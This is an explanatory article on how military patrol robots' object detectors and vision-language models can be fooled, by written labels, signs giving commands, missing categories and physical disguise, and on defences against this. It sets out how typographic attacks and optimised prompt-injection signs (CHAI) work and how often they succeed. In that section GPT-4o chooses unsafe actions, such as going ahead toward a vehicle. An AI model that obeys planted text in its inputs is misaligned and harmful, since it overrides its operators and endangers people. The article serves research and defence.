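# Military patrol robots that can be fooled by disguised objects: missed bombs, wrongful attacks, testing and fail-safes

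## Military patrol robots and the example of the mislabelled bomb

A military patrol robot is an uncrewed ground vehicle or legged robot that guards an area, scouts ahead of soldiers or checks a route for danger. Some carry weapons, and many do not. A person usually steers the robot, but armies increasingly add an object detector, software that marks the objects in a camera image and names each one, such as "person" or "truck". This helps a tired operator watching a small screen from far away. However, an enemy can use a disguise or a label to make the software name an object wrongly. The usual example is a robot that passes a bomb because someone has written "soccer ball" on it.

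A system that mislabels an object or person can miss a threat (a false negative) by treating something dangerous as harmless, or raise a false alarm (a false positive) by treating something harmless as dangerous. A false alarm from an unarmed robot mostly wastes time, but one from an armed robot can lead to a wrongful engagement, the use of force against a person or object that is not a lawful target. The mislabelled bomb is an example of a missed threat, but the same weakness can also cause false alarms.

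### What the robots do today

Some military robots patrol the perimeters of bases. In November 2020, Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida demonstrated four-legged robots for this job, and a squadron commander there told the U.S. Air Force that his unit was the first in the Department of Defense to use them this way. The first deliveries followed in March 2021. Del Valle, writing for the base, quoted an official who called the robot a "mobile sensor platform" that could cover remote corners while human guards watched the rest. *Portland Air National Guard Base puts robot dog to work* (Klein, 2022) describes another base that received one in December 2021. These robots are unarmed, but the US Army has also tried one with a rifle on its back for shooting at drones. In the footage that TWZ examined in *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones*, people appear to control the gun from tablets.

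Ukraine uses ground robots on a much larger scale. Its forces completed 31,398 missions with them in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The defence ministry's monthly figures, printed in full in Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026), rose every month, with the largest increase between July and August. The number of military units using ground robots nearly doubled, from 117 in January to 230 in May, War on the Rocks reported.

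Those totals include logistics and evacuation missions, in which robots carry ammunition and food forward and bring wounded soldiers back. They therefore show how common ground robots have become, but not how many of them patrol. Units also earn points for each logged mission and spend them on equipment, which gives them a reason to log every run, though the ministry says it verifies each one.

The robots do patrol-like work as well as cargo runs. The Kyiv Independent lists reconnaissance, mine-laying and demining among their other jobs, and Ukrainska Pravda's *The Ukrainian military is set to receive 15,000 combat robots this year* (2025) describes robots that plant and defuse mines. Some demining vehicles already use AI, according to *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a survey from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. Most ground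 robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy finds them, Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* reports.

Ukrainian army officials say the best-known exception, a robot with a mounted machine gun, held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025 with no soldiers beside it. Kirichenko (2026), who reported their claim in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, adds that the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. That makes about 22 service stops, so people were never very far away. BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026) identified the machine as the Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle that an operator controls by tablet. Its targeting software, trained on combat footage, has one mode that flags any movement in view and another that looks only for enemy soldiers.

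A movement alarm does not need to identify what moved, so no label can fool it, but a stray dog or a fleeing villager will set it off. The soldier mode should raise fewer needless alarms, but it depends entirely on the software classifying people correctly.

BGR also counted about 550 ground robot models from 270 Ukrainian manufacturers. Because the hardware varies so much, finding out how one model can be fooled may reveal little about the others.

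### What the software does and what people still do

The fullest public account of the division of labour is Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a CSIS report published in March 2025 and based on dozens of interviews. She found that AI did separate, narrow jobs: analysing footage, recognising targets, and guiding a drone over the last stretch of its flight. People still decided whether to attack. To recognise a target, the software detects an object, classifies it, and then tracks it as it moves. In combat, target recognition worked at an average range of about one kilometre, up from 300 metres earlier.

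Even the operations that sound most robotic fit this description. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked with dozens of ground robots and aerial drones but no infantry. Some robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns, but people steered all of them remotely. When President Zelensky announced in April 2026 that unmanned systems alone had taken a Russian position, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) pointed out that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous".

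ZIR, one example of naming software in Bondar's study, is a camera and computer the size of a bar of soap that fits onto strike drones. It recognises types including infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. It is a fixed-list detector, which means it can only apply names from the list it was trained on. The types Bondar lists include neither balls nor roadside bombs. A detector of this kind either misses an unlisted object or labels it as the closest type on its list.

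The alternative is a vision-language model, which developers train on images and text together. It can match an image to any written description or answer questions about it, so nobody has to foresee every object. It also learns what written words look like, which makes it vulnerable to a typographic attack, in which someone places misleading words in a scene so that the model names an object by the words instead of its appearance. Training a fixed-list detector does much less to teach it what letters mean. Ukrainian firms were mostly training small models for cheap onboard chips when Bondar interviewed them, which suggests, but does not prove, that the soccer-ball trick would have worked on few machines.

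The ability to read text is still useful for a patrol robot. Deccan Herald reports that in the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers facing explosive-laden ground robots raised a cardboard sign above their trench reading "We want to surrender". People were controlling the robots remotely and could understand the sign. A detector with a fixed list of categories would have labelled the soldiers only as "infantry".

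Self-driving for ground robots has advanced faster than Bondar expected. She called it largely unexplored in Ukraine, and about a year and a half later two units each claimed the world's first combat mission with it. The Achilles brigade and the manufacturer TENCORE ran a 17-hour mission in late August 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). In the Lava regiment's mission, an operator drove 1.4 kilometres of the route, according to the regiment's own figures in Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* (2026). UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) therefore overstates the robot's autonomy when it describes nearly 20 kilometres covered without operator intervention.

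Neither system, as described, is meant to find bombs. TENCORE's software uses an obstacle's size and nature to judge whether it blocks the way, without identifying the exact object, so it treats a fallen tree and a wrecked car alike. In the Lava mission, a second robot had already scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model, and the soldiers said that self-driving left operators freer to look out for mines and drone ambushes. Finding bombs is therefore left to a person who no longer has to drive, but this arrangement may not last. In the Lava regiment's announcement, the commander of its ground-robot battalion said that the driver is becoming a "dispatcher", and that the goal is for one dispatcher to run several vehicles at once. The dispatcher would then have less attention to give each vehicle.

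People also still do the firing, at least officially. One Ukrainian official told Small Wars Journal (2026) that letting ground robots decide to kill would be "a very dangerous development", because children and old people still live in the areas where the army fights. A Ukrainian drone developer, however, has said that ten aerial drones tested near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 found and killed Russian soldiers with no human approval. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) noted that Kyiv has not confirmed this, and the claim does not involve ground robots. If it is true, the policy that a person always decides already had exceptions by mid-2024.

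### Where the soccer ball comes from

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report released by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on 17 May 2021, examines data problems in autonomous military systems. According to the report, an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to build and test it. War rarely meets these requirements, because conditions are harsh and change quickly, and the enemy wants the system to fail. Testers can sample only a small part of what a battlefield will present, so a system will sometimes perform worse in the field than in tests. Holland Michel concluded that some failures are certain to happen but impossible to anticipate. An army can know that its robot will one day mislabel something without being able to predict what or where.

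Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list the most common data faults behind such failures: missing data, poor data, false data, and a mismatch between the data used in development and the data encountered in use. A mislabelled bomb does not quite fit this list, because the camera works and captures a sharp image of the label, but the label itself is false.

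The mislabelled bomb appears in journalist Kelsey Atherton's Popular Science article about the report, *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, published the day the report was released. Atherton described a laboratory trick in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple and an object-recognition program identified the apple as an iPod. He wrote that a robot clearing a street of explosives "might overlook" an obvious booby-trapped bomb if its label said "soccer ball". This example is hypothetical and depends on several assumptions, including that the robot uses a model that reads text, that it has no other sensor to contradict the camera, and that nobody is watching the video.

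The same article also describes a real case. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated software for telling military vehicles from civilian ones. In the demonstration video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets, without any enemy interference.

The mislabelled bomb only partly illustrates Holland Michel's argument. UNIDIR (2021) quoted him as saying that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", but misleading labels are now a known problem that testers can look for. As Atherton himself pointed out, if tests show that a camera confuses trees with civilians, soldiers know to watch for that, but if an error never came up in testing, they have no reason for doubt until the shooting is over.

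The label matters more as an example of deliberate attack than of accidental confusion. An enemy who discovers such an error will reproduce it on purpose where it does most harm, even if it rarely happens by accident, so a low error rate in ordinary testing is little reassurance. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, observed that until recently hardly anyone had treated the deliberate manipulation of autonomous weapons as a serious possibility, although the debate about such weapons had been going on for over a decade.

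### From the image to the action

Spazian and colleagues recommend treating autonomous weapons as "systems of systems", in which the AI is one component among sensors, controls and much else. This advice suits patrol robots well, because a mislabelled bomb causes harm only if the error gets through the whole chain of sensor, detector, stored map, decision rule, human supervisor and action.

The first step is sensing, often with more than one sensor. The Droid has wide-angle, narrow-angle and thermal cameras, and the Lava robots' route came from a laser scanner. A laser scanner measures distance, so it records an object's shape but almost nothing of any writing on it.

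The detector names the objects in an image and gives each name a confidence score. A score of 0.93 for "ball" means a 93 per cent chance that the object is a ball only if about 93 in 100 of all the answers the model scores at 0.93 are right. Developers can check this only on the images they have, which do not include an object that someone has prepared to deceive the model.

If a robot has a stored map of the road from yesterday, it can flag a new object beside the road however it labels the object. But maps can also spread the mistake. Bondar found that Ukraine's military increasingly requires uncrewed systems to feed what they find into shared digital maps such as Delta. A stretch of road wrongly entered as clear would then appear that way to people who never saw the original image.

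Next, a decision rule determines how the system responds to the detector's output. The simplest kind raises an alarm when the estimated probability of danger exceeds a set level, called the alarm threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 5 per cent, and that the software puts the chance of a bomb at 20 per cent for the bare object and 1 per cent once the label is on. The label then prevents the alarm. If it had lowered the estimate only to 8 per cent, the alarm would still have sounded, even with "ball" as the most likely name. A rule that considered only the most likely name would not have raised an alarm in that case.

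The supervisor may be in a basement several kilometres back, watching through a camera mounted close to the ground and perhaps a second one on a drone overhead. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) describes this pair of views as normal. The supervisor can in principle overrule every earlier step, but has no reason to look twice if no alarm sounds. People also tend to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias). In an example Holland Michel gave Popular Science, a reconnaissance drone wrongly rates an area as almost free of civilians, and the soldiers who act on the rating have no sign that it is faulty and perhaps no time to check.

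The last step is the robot's action. After a false alarm, the robot visibly reacts: it stops, calls for help or, if it is armed and a person agrees, fires. After a missed threat, it keeps driving, and the soldiers behind it assume the road is safe.

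## How a written label can change what the robot sees

Whether a false label has any effect depends on how the software identifies objects. Most research on the question uses CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, or one of its many descendants. Developers also build other systems on these models, including object detectors and chatbots that answer questions about pictures, so a weakness in CLIP can appear in products with other names.

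### From an image to a name

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. The image network turns a photograph into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The text network does the same for a phrase such as "a photo of a bomb". OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million images with their captions, so that each image's vector would point in nearly the same direction as its caption's vector.

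To name an object, someone first writes a list of candidate names. The text network turns each name into a vector, and the software calculates the cosine similarity between that vector and the image's vector. This is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software then multiplies every similarity by a fixed scale and applies a function called softmax, which turns the results into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. In the notation of Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, slightly rearranged, the probability of name i is

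p(i) = exp(s × cos(x, wᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s × cos(x, wⱼ))

where x is the image's vector, wᵢ is the vector of name i, s is the scale, and the sum runs over every name on the list. (Azuma and Matsui divide by a "temperature" instead, so a scale of 100 is a temperature of 0.01.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scale is 100 and the list contains only "bomb" and "ball". An image of an unlabelled bomb has a similarity of 0.27 to "bomb" and 0.22 to "ball". Multiplying by the scale gives 27 and 22, so the probability of "bomb" is 1 / (1 + exp(−5)), or 99.3 per cent. If someone attaches a label that changes the similarities to 0.25 for "bomb" and 0.29 for "ball", the probability of "ball" becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or 98.2 per cent.

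Adding the label raises the image's similarity to "ball" by 0.07 and lowers its similarity to "bomb" by only 0.02. The large scale turns these small shifts into near-certainty, whether the answer is "bomb" or "ball". With a scale of 10, the answers would be the same, but the confidence scores would be only 62 per cent for "bomb" without the label and 60 per cent for "ball" with it.

By the same arithmetic, a robot with the 5 per cent alarm threshold from the earlier example stays silent once the score for "ball" exceeds the score for "bomb" by about 0.03. In the worked case the gap is 0.04, which lowers the estimated probability of a bomb to 1.8 per cent.

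The list of names also affects the result, because softmax divides the full 100 per cent among the names on it. If the list contained only "ball" at 0.22 and "rock" at 0.20, the model would classify the bare bomb as a ball with 88 per cent confidence, even with no written label on it. A confidence score from this kind of model only compares the listed names with each other, so it cannot show that none of them fits.

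### Why the words count

CLIP was trained to match images from the web to their captions. These images often contain words that also appear in the captions, such as the name on a shop front or a book cover, so recognising those words makes the matching more accurate. But nothing in this training required CLIP to distinguish an object from the written word for it. A picture of a ball and a picture of the word "ball" both match the phrase "a photo of a ball".

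The two get mixed inside the image network, which usually cuts a picture into small square patches and gives each patch its own vector. An additional vector, the class token, gathers information from all the patches through components called attention heads and ends up representing the whole image. Each layer of the network has many heads, and each head gives every patch a weight and passes on information from the patch in proportion to that weight.

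In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that carry information about written words. They added false words to photographs, then trained simple classifiers to recover either the object or the word from the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers. The word was hard to recover in the early layers, but accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99 per cent by the last layer in every model tested.

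They next placed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to that strip. Most heads gave the strip no extra attention. A few, all in the second half of the network, gave it far more than the rest did. In the smallest model, the researchers eventually switched off 8 of the 144 heads.

A head might attend to text without influencing the answer, so Hufe and colleagues also changed the weights by hand. Shifting these heads' attention away from the patches greatly reduced the effect of false words, and shifting it towards the patches increased the effect. One of their examples, a picture of a firearm with a false label, is similar to the mislabelled bomb. The original model gave the picture a 96.8 per cent probability of being a banana and a 3.2 per cent probability of being a firearm. After the change, the probability for "firearm" was 75.4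 per cent. With a 5 per cent alarm threshold, the original model would have missed the threat and the changed model would have raised an alarm, though this is a single picture chosen to illustrate the method.

### From one apple to 1,162 photographs

The apple labelled "iPod" comes from research that OpenAI published in March 2021. According to the credits in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), CLIP's developer Alec Radford first noticed that the model was learning to read. When the team found that it was using text to classify images, he suggested trying to fool it with text.

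The first trick used a single artificial neuron that responded both to pictures of piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made the model classify the dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* named such tricks "typographic attacks" and argued that they were not just an academic problem. Handwriting worked as well, as the apple showed. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* also describes a dog that was classified as a pizza because the word "pizza" was in the picture.

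The apple experiment may not show that the model failed to recognise the apple. The picture contained both an apple and the word "iPod", and the model had to choose one name from a list. If the list had included "an apple with a note saying iPod", the model might have chosen that, and one of the defences described below depends on this possibility. However, a robot that acts on a single name from a list written in advance can still be fooled.

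*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the trick works, which a few striking pictures cannot show. It used 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside the object. Nine people took the pictures with different phones, indoors and outdoors, and the set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers also made a second version of every photograph, painting over the writing but leaving the note in place, so any difference in results between the two versions comes from the word rather than the paper.

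Researchers tested 99 models that work by matching images to names, as CLIP does. On average, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points when a written label was visible. They also tested larger models that answer questions in text, and some of these did much better.

| Model | Correct without the word | Correct with the word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA, 8 billion parameters | 98.1% | 39.5% |
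| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The test offered only two answers, the object's real name and the word on the note. Random guessing would get half of them right. The OpenAI CLIP model did worse than that, which means the notes were steering it towards the wrong answer. The format also leaves out much of what a patrol robot would face. The models could not name a third object, mention both the object and the note, or decline to answer.

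It is unclear whether offering the model only two choices makes the problem look larger or smaller than it is. Azuma and Matsui used longer lists, containing all the object names and label words in each set of photographs. A standard CLIP model averaged 46.8 per cent accuracy on three sets of real photographs with false labels. The weakness therefore does not depend on having only two choices, though a longer list also produces more mistakes that the false labels did not cause.

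The loss averaged 26 points but varied widely between models. Some lost more than 65 points, while a few small ones lost nothing. Those few had trained on relatively little data and were right only about 73 to 90 per cent of the time even without the word. Presumably they had not learned to read well enough for the word to affect them.

Training data also made a large difference among the better models. Versions of one mid-sized design scored from 68 to 92 per cent with the word visible, depending on their training dataset. Larger notes lowered scores more, as did dividing the image into smaller patches. The number of parameters in a CLIP-type model had no clear effect. An army that buys a robot with "a CLIP-based detector" therefore knows very little about the robot's vulnerability to written labels until it tests that exact model.

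### Do newer models still fall for it?

GPT-4o lost fewer than 3 percentage points on the same photographs. It got about 37 of the 1,162 wrong with the word visible and about 6 wrong without it. The likely reason is the language model attached to the image network. Westerhoff and colleagues point to LLaVA, an open family of models that uses the same OpenAI CLIP image network that did so badly on its own. LLaVA was right 39.5 per cent of the time with a small language model and 84.9 per cent with a much larger one. The larger language model seems better at working out which part of the picture the question is about.

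A larger model is not always harder to fool, since the 90-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the question made almost no difference. Retraining LLaVA with an image network that had resisted the notes better when tested alone did not help either.

The good results come from models that run in large data centres. A ground robot may have only a small onboard computer and an unreliable radio link, and Ukrainian firms were mostly training small models for cheap chips. Small models fit more easily on a robot, but a false label may well reduce their accuracy more than it does for large models.

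GPT-4o dates from 2024, and there is little direct evidence about its successors. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested three more recent open model families, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3, with multiple-choice questions about pictures that contained misleading text. Overall accuracy ranged from 44 per cent for the smallest Gemma3 model to 70 per cent for a mid-sized Qwen3-VL. These questions were harder than naming one object, so the misleading text probably did not cause all of the errors.

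The closest result for the commercial models of 2026 comes from a test of reading. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on images in which sharply outlined text lay on top of softly shaded text. When asked only to transcribe what was there, the models copied the sharp text exactly in 80 to 99 per cent of the images but almost never got the shaded text, which human volunteers read 96 per cent of the time. When the researchers shrank the images, neither humans nor models could see the sharp text, and the models read the shaded text almost perfectly.

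Current models can read a clear label, though which words they can read may depend on how large the sign appears in the image. This does not show whether the label would make them misidentify the object. GPT-4o could also read the sticky notes, yet it usually named the object correctly. Repeating the SCAM test on the 2026 models would show whether labels mislead them, but no such result appears to be public.

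### Detectors that never learned the words

A fixed-list detector, by contrast, is trained on images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects and given each box a category number, such as 3 for trucks. The detector learns which visual patterns go with each number, and its last layer produces one score for each category. The word "truck" appears only at the end, when ordinary software looks up the category number in a table and shows the name on the operator's screen.

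Sticking a sheet of paper with "ball" written on it to a bomb changes some pixels, but this detector has no text network and no vector for the word, so nothing in it connects the word with balls. The detector may still miss the bomb because the paper covers part of it, but a blank sheet would have much the same effect.

A partial exception is lettering that appears often on one kind of object in the training images. If most of the delivery vans carried the same company's name, the detector could learn that lettering as a pattern that goes with vans, just as it might learn the shape of a headlight. It would then respond to those letters in that style, but would still be unable to read other text.

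This explanation follows from how the detectors work, but direct tests of it are hard to find. The Decoder reports OpenAI's view that the weakness is specific to CLIP and comes from training on text and images together. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) likewise state in *CHAI* that simpler recognition networks are not vulnerable to attacks with written signs, but they did not test any of these networks.

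The word "detector" on a specification sheet does not distinguish the two kinds. RegionCLIP is an object detector built from CLIP so that users could search for any object they can describe. Azuma and Matsui tested it on a standard set of images after adding false words to the objects. When they gave RegionCLIP the correct boxes around the objects, so that it only had to name what was inside, the false words lowered its score on a common 0-to-100 measure of detection accuracy from 65.5 to 25.0. When it also had to find the boxes, the score fell from 29.6 to 11.0.

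A buyer would therefore do better to ask whether users can make the robot look for a new kind of object by typing its name, without retraining. If they can, the system almost certainly compares images with text, and false labels are a risk. A fixed-list detector, such as the Ukrainian ZIR module, avoids that risk but must be retrained to find new kinds of objects.

### When the sign gives an order

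Unlike a false label, which is meant to make the robot misidentify an object, a written command can change what the robot does even when its software has described the scene correctly. This can happen when a vision-language model also chooses the robot's actions, because the model processes both its operator's text instructions and any text the camera picks up, with no firm barrier between the two.

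Burbano and colleagues studied such commands using a method called CHAI. They assume an attacker who can put up a sign where the camera will see it, but cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software. The attacker also knows the instructions given to the vehicle's model and can send test images to the same model in advance. CHAI first has another language model propose short phrases and gives it feedback on which ones worked. An optimisation program then searches for the combination of wording and appearance that succeeds across many different images, because the attacker will not know exactly what the camera sees when the vehicle arrives.

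The researchers tested these signs on GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller open model, in three tasks. In the first, a drone making an emergency landing had to choose the safer of two rooftops. In the second, a car had to decide whether to stop for pedestrians. In the third, a drone had to find a particular police car. They counted an attack as successful when the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

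With GPT-4o, the signs succeeded in 72.8 per cent of the landing images, 81.8 per cent of the driving images and 92 per cent of the tracking images. (The paper's introduction gives 95.5 per cent for tracking, which does not match its tables.) The rates barely changed on images that the optimisation had not used. The signs' effect on InternVL is less clear because the model often made the same mistake without them. On new driving images, it gave the attacker's answer 51 per cent of the time with the sign and 33 per cent of the time without it.

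Most of these tests used separate still images, but for the landing task the researchers also simulated complete flights, in which the view changed as the drone moved. The drone chose the safe roof every time when there was no sign, but went to the dangerous roof in 92 per cent of the flights when that roof had a sign on it.

The researchers then printed the signs and tested them on a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its path, so the correct decision was to stop. GPT-4o gave the wrong command, to go ahead, in 4.3 per cent of cases with no sign, 87.8 per cent with a sign on the vehicle in front and 92.5 per cent with a sign beside the path. For InternVL, the rates were 17.4 per cent with no sign, 54.3 per cent with a sign on the vehicle and 42.1 per cent with a sign beside the path. The researchers scored the models' decisions on photographs from the car's camera, taken under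 varied lighting and from different positions, so these are rates of dangerous commands, not collisions.

GPT-4o's written explanations show how commands differ from labels. In one case, its explanation mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of hitting it, then gave the sign as the reason to proceed. The model had identified everything in the scene correctly but erred in choosing the action, so a better detector would not have helped.

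In the police car task, the sign put the name of the police force on an ordinary car, and the drone's software picked that car. This sign was a false label, although Burbano and colleagues group it with the commands. It worked because it matched the description the drone was searching for. If a patrol robot looking for a described vehicle made the same mistake, it would raise a false alarm about an ordinary car with people in it.

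Only a well-prepared attacker could expect these success rates. Some plain signs in the paper did not change the driving model's decision. In the landing task, good wording in an ordinary design succeeded against GPT-4o only 25.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent after the full search. To reach the higher figure, an enemy would need access to the same model and its instructions. That is a real obstacle, but it may be temporary, because armies often lose ground robots to the enemy and a captured robot may contain both.

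Burbano and colleagues doubt that a robot could simply refuse instructions from strangers. A driverless car has to obey a road worker holding a sign, and nobody can list every road worker in advance. Refusing strangers is easier for a military robot, because an army knows who may command it and does not need to give orders through the camera. But a rule against obeying strangers would stop a written command only if something other than the vision-language model enforced it, and it would not stop a false label, which gives no order.

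### Defences inside the model

Three recent methods are meant to make CLIP-type models less sensitive to written words in images while keeping the models' original training.

Defense-Prefix, by Azuma and Matsui, places one learned vector in front of each name on the list, so that the model compares the image with something like "a photo of a [real] bomb" instead of "a photo of a bomb". "Real" is a loose translation, since the vector does not correspond to any English word. The researchers trained the vector on pairs of images with and without a false word, rewarding correct answers on the image with the word and penalising any change in the answers on the clean one. As in the objection to the apple experiment, the image's vector contains information about the object as well as the word, and a better-phrased question can bring it out.

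The prefix raised average accuracy on real photographs with false labels from 46.8 to 64.5 per cent, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.64 points. It also works on RegionCLIP without further training, but recovered less than half of the loss there. False labels cut RegionCLIP's score from 65.5 to 25.0, and the prefix brought it back up to 41.0.

Dyslexify changes the image network instead. Hufe and colleagues rank the attention heads by how much they attend to text, then block them one at a time from passing anything to the class token. They keep a head blocked only if this improves results on images with false words, and they end the process before accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by a full percentage point. On a standard image set with false words added, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points across the five models they tested.

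This change also makes the model much worse at reading. Accuracy on a word-recognition test fell by 8 to 30 percentage points, with one model dropping from about 66 per cent to 36. A robot that only looks for suspicious objects may not need to read, but one that should notice a minefield warning or a written offer of surrender does.

The method also worked on a specialised model for diagnosing skin lesions. False words had cut that model's accuracy on one set of melanoma images from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent, and Dyslexify brought it back to 81.4. The model had CLIP's weakness to written words despite being highly specialised, so a model adapted to military images might have it too.

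Liu and colleagues published the newest of the three in July 2026. It also looks for heads that carry text, but it needs far less data, about 1,280 images with added words. It examines each head's output along many randomly chosen directions and checks, for each direction, whether the signal comes mainly from the part of the image with the text. If a head stands out statistically from others in the same layer, the method removes its influence on the class token. The search takes less than a minute on one powerful processor and involves no training.

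Liu and colleagues compared all three methods on the same five CLIP-type models. The table shows averages for 1,000 photographs with handwritten false labels and for ordinary images without them. The undefended models' figure for ordinary images comes from Hufe and colleagues, who used the same five models.

| Defence | Correct with false labels | Correct on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 81.2% |
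| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify, with the same small amount of data | 67.0% | 81.3% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 71.7% | 81.0% |

The new method's best result was on a large model, whose score rose from 53.4 to 76.2 per cent. The share of photographs in which the model answered with the word on the label fell from 42.0 to 14.4 per cent, so roughly one false label in seven still worked.

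The table shows a negligible average loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but the loss can be larger on difficult distinctions. When Hufe and colleagues tested one model on telling similar types of aircraft apart, its accuracy fell by 1.7 points with Dyslexify and 3.4 with Defense-Prefix. Military recognition involves many such distinctions, so an army would need to measure the loss on its own categories.

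None of these methods helps much with models that answer questions in text. Dyslexify protects only the class token, but models such as LLaVA also take information directly from the patches, which still contain the words. Liu and colleagues tried to solve this by switching off their selected heads completely for every patch. Overall accuracy on pictures with misleading text rose by between 0 and 1.7 points across the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3 models. The heads that account for much of CLIP's weakness are therefore apparently only a small part of the problem in these newer models.

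Hufe and colleagues also did not test attacks tailored to Dyslexify, and they acknowledge that an attacker might craft images that draw more attention from the heads they identified. An enemy who met a defended robot would have reason to look for labels that still work. Blurring any text before the image reached the model did even better than Dyslexify in the paper's tests, but like the other defences it deals only with words.

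## Disguises that use no words

A detector that cannot read text can still mislabel a bomb as a ball. This can happen without any deception if the detector has no label for the bomb. An enemy can also confuse it with unusual movement, a computer-generated pattern or paint.

### A list with balls but no bombs

Many developers start from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of 328,000 photographs in which people have outlined and named everyday objects. To choose the names, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014, *Microsoft COCO*) combined an older list with common words for visible things, and asked children aged four to eight to name every object they saw. They narrowed the resulting 272 candidates to 91, favouring names that were common and useful and dropping those for which 5,000 examples would be hard to find. The 2014 release uses 80 of the 91.

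*What's in a Question* (2017) points out that one of the 80, "sports ball", covers footballs, basketballs and baseballs. The list has no "bomb", which was unlikely to appear because the method used to compile the list depends on what children see around them.

A detector trained on COCO, like any detector with a fixed list of object names, will either miss a bomb or give it the closest name on the list. The detector discards any box whose best score falls below a cut-off. If the outline of a round, dark explosive the size of a football lifts the score for "sports ball" above the cut-off, the operator's screen labels it a ball. Otherwise the screen marks nothing at that spot.

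Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) studied both errors in *FindMeIfYouCan* by showing several detectors objects that were not on their lists. The detectors did not mark most of these objects. They were more likely to mislabel an object that resembled something on the list, such as a fox when the list included "dog", and they usually left objects unlike anything on the list unmarked. One detector trained on road scenes marked nothing in 59 per cent of the photographs in one set. The test included no bombs, but if the same pattern held, detectors would be more likely to label a round bomb as a ball and to miss an oddly shaped one.

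The confidence score gives little warning of either error. Zhang, Lu and Betz (*Beyond Known Objects*, 2026) used the 80 COCO names as the known list and found that a standard detector's scores for unlisted objects largely overlapped with its scores for empty background. They then added a small component that estimates whether a box contains any object. In their hardest test, it found only 39 per cent of the unlisted objects, compared with 10 to 38 per cent for four earlier methods.

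Military developers can write their own lists, as the makers of the Ukrainian ZIR module did. Adding "bomb" to the list would help a robot recognize the kinds of bomb in its training images. But people build improvised bombs out of whatever is at hand, so no set of images will cover them all.

### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, once let eight US Marines try to fool a robot designed to detect people. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes the test in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. The Marines first spent six days helping to train the robot's software, Futurism reports. They then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected, according to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* (2023).

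The robot did not detect any of the eight people. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling, and another stripped a fir tree and walked along disguised as one, with only his smile showing.

According to Scharre, "the AI had been trained to detect humans walking". Training adjusts a detector until it gives the right answers on its training images, but this doesn't ensure right answers on very different ones. If everyone in the training images is walking, the detector can find them by an upright outline with a head on top and two legs below, without learning anything more general about people. A somersaulting Marine's head and legs are in arrangements that the training images did not contain. The box and the branches covered the Marines' heads and legs almost completely.

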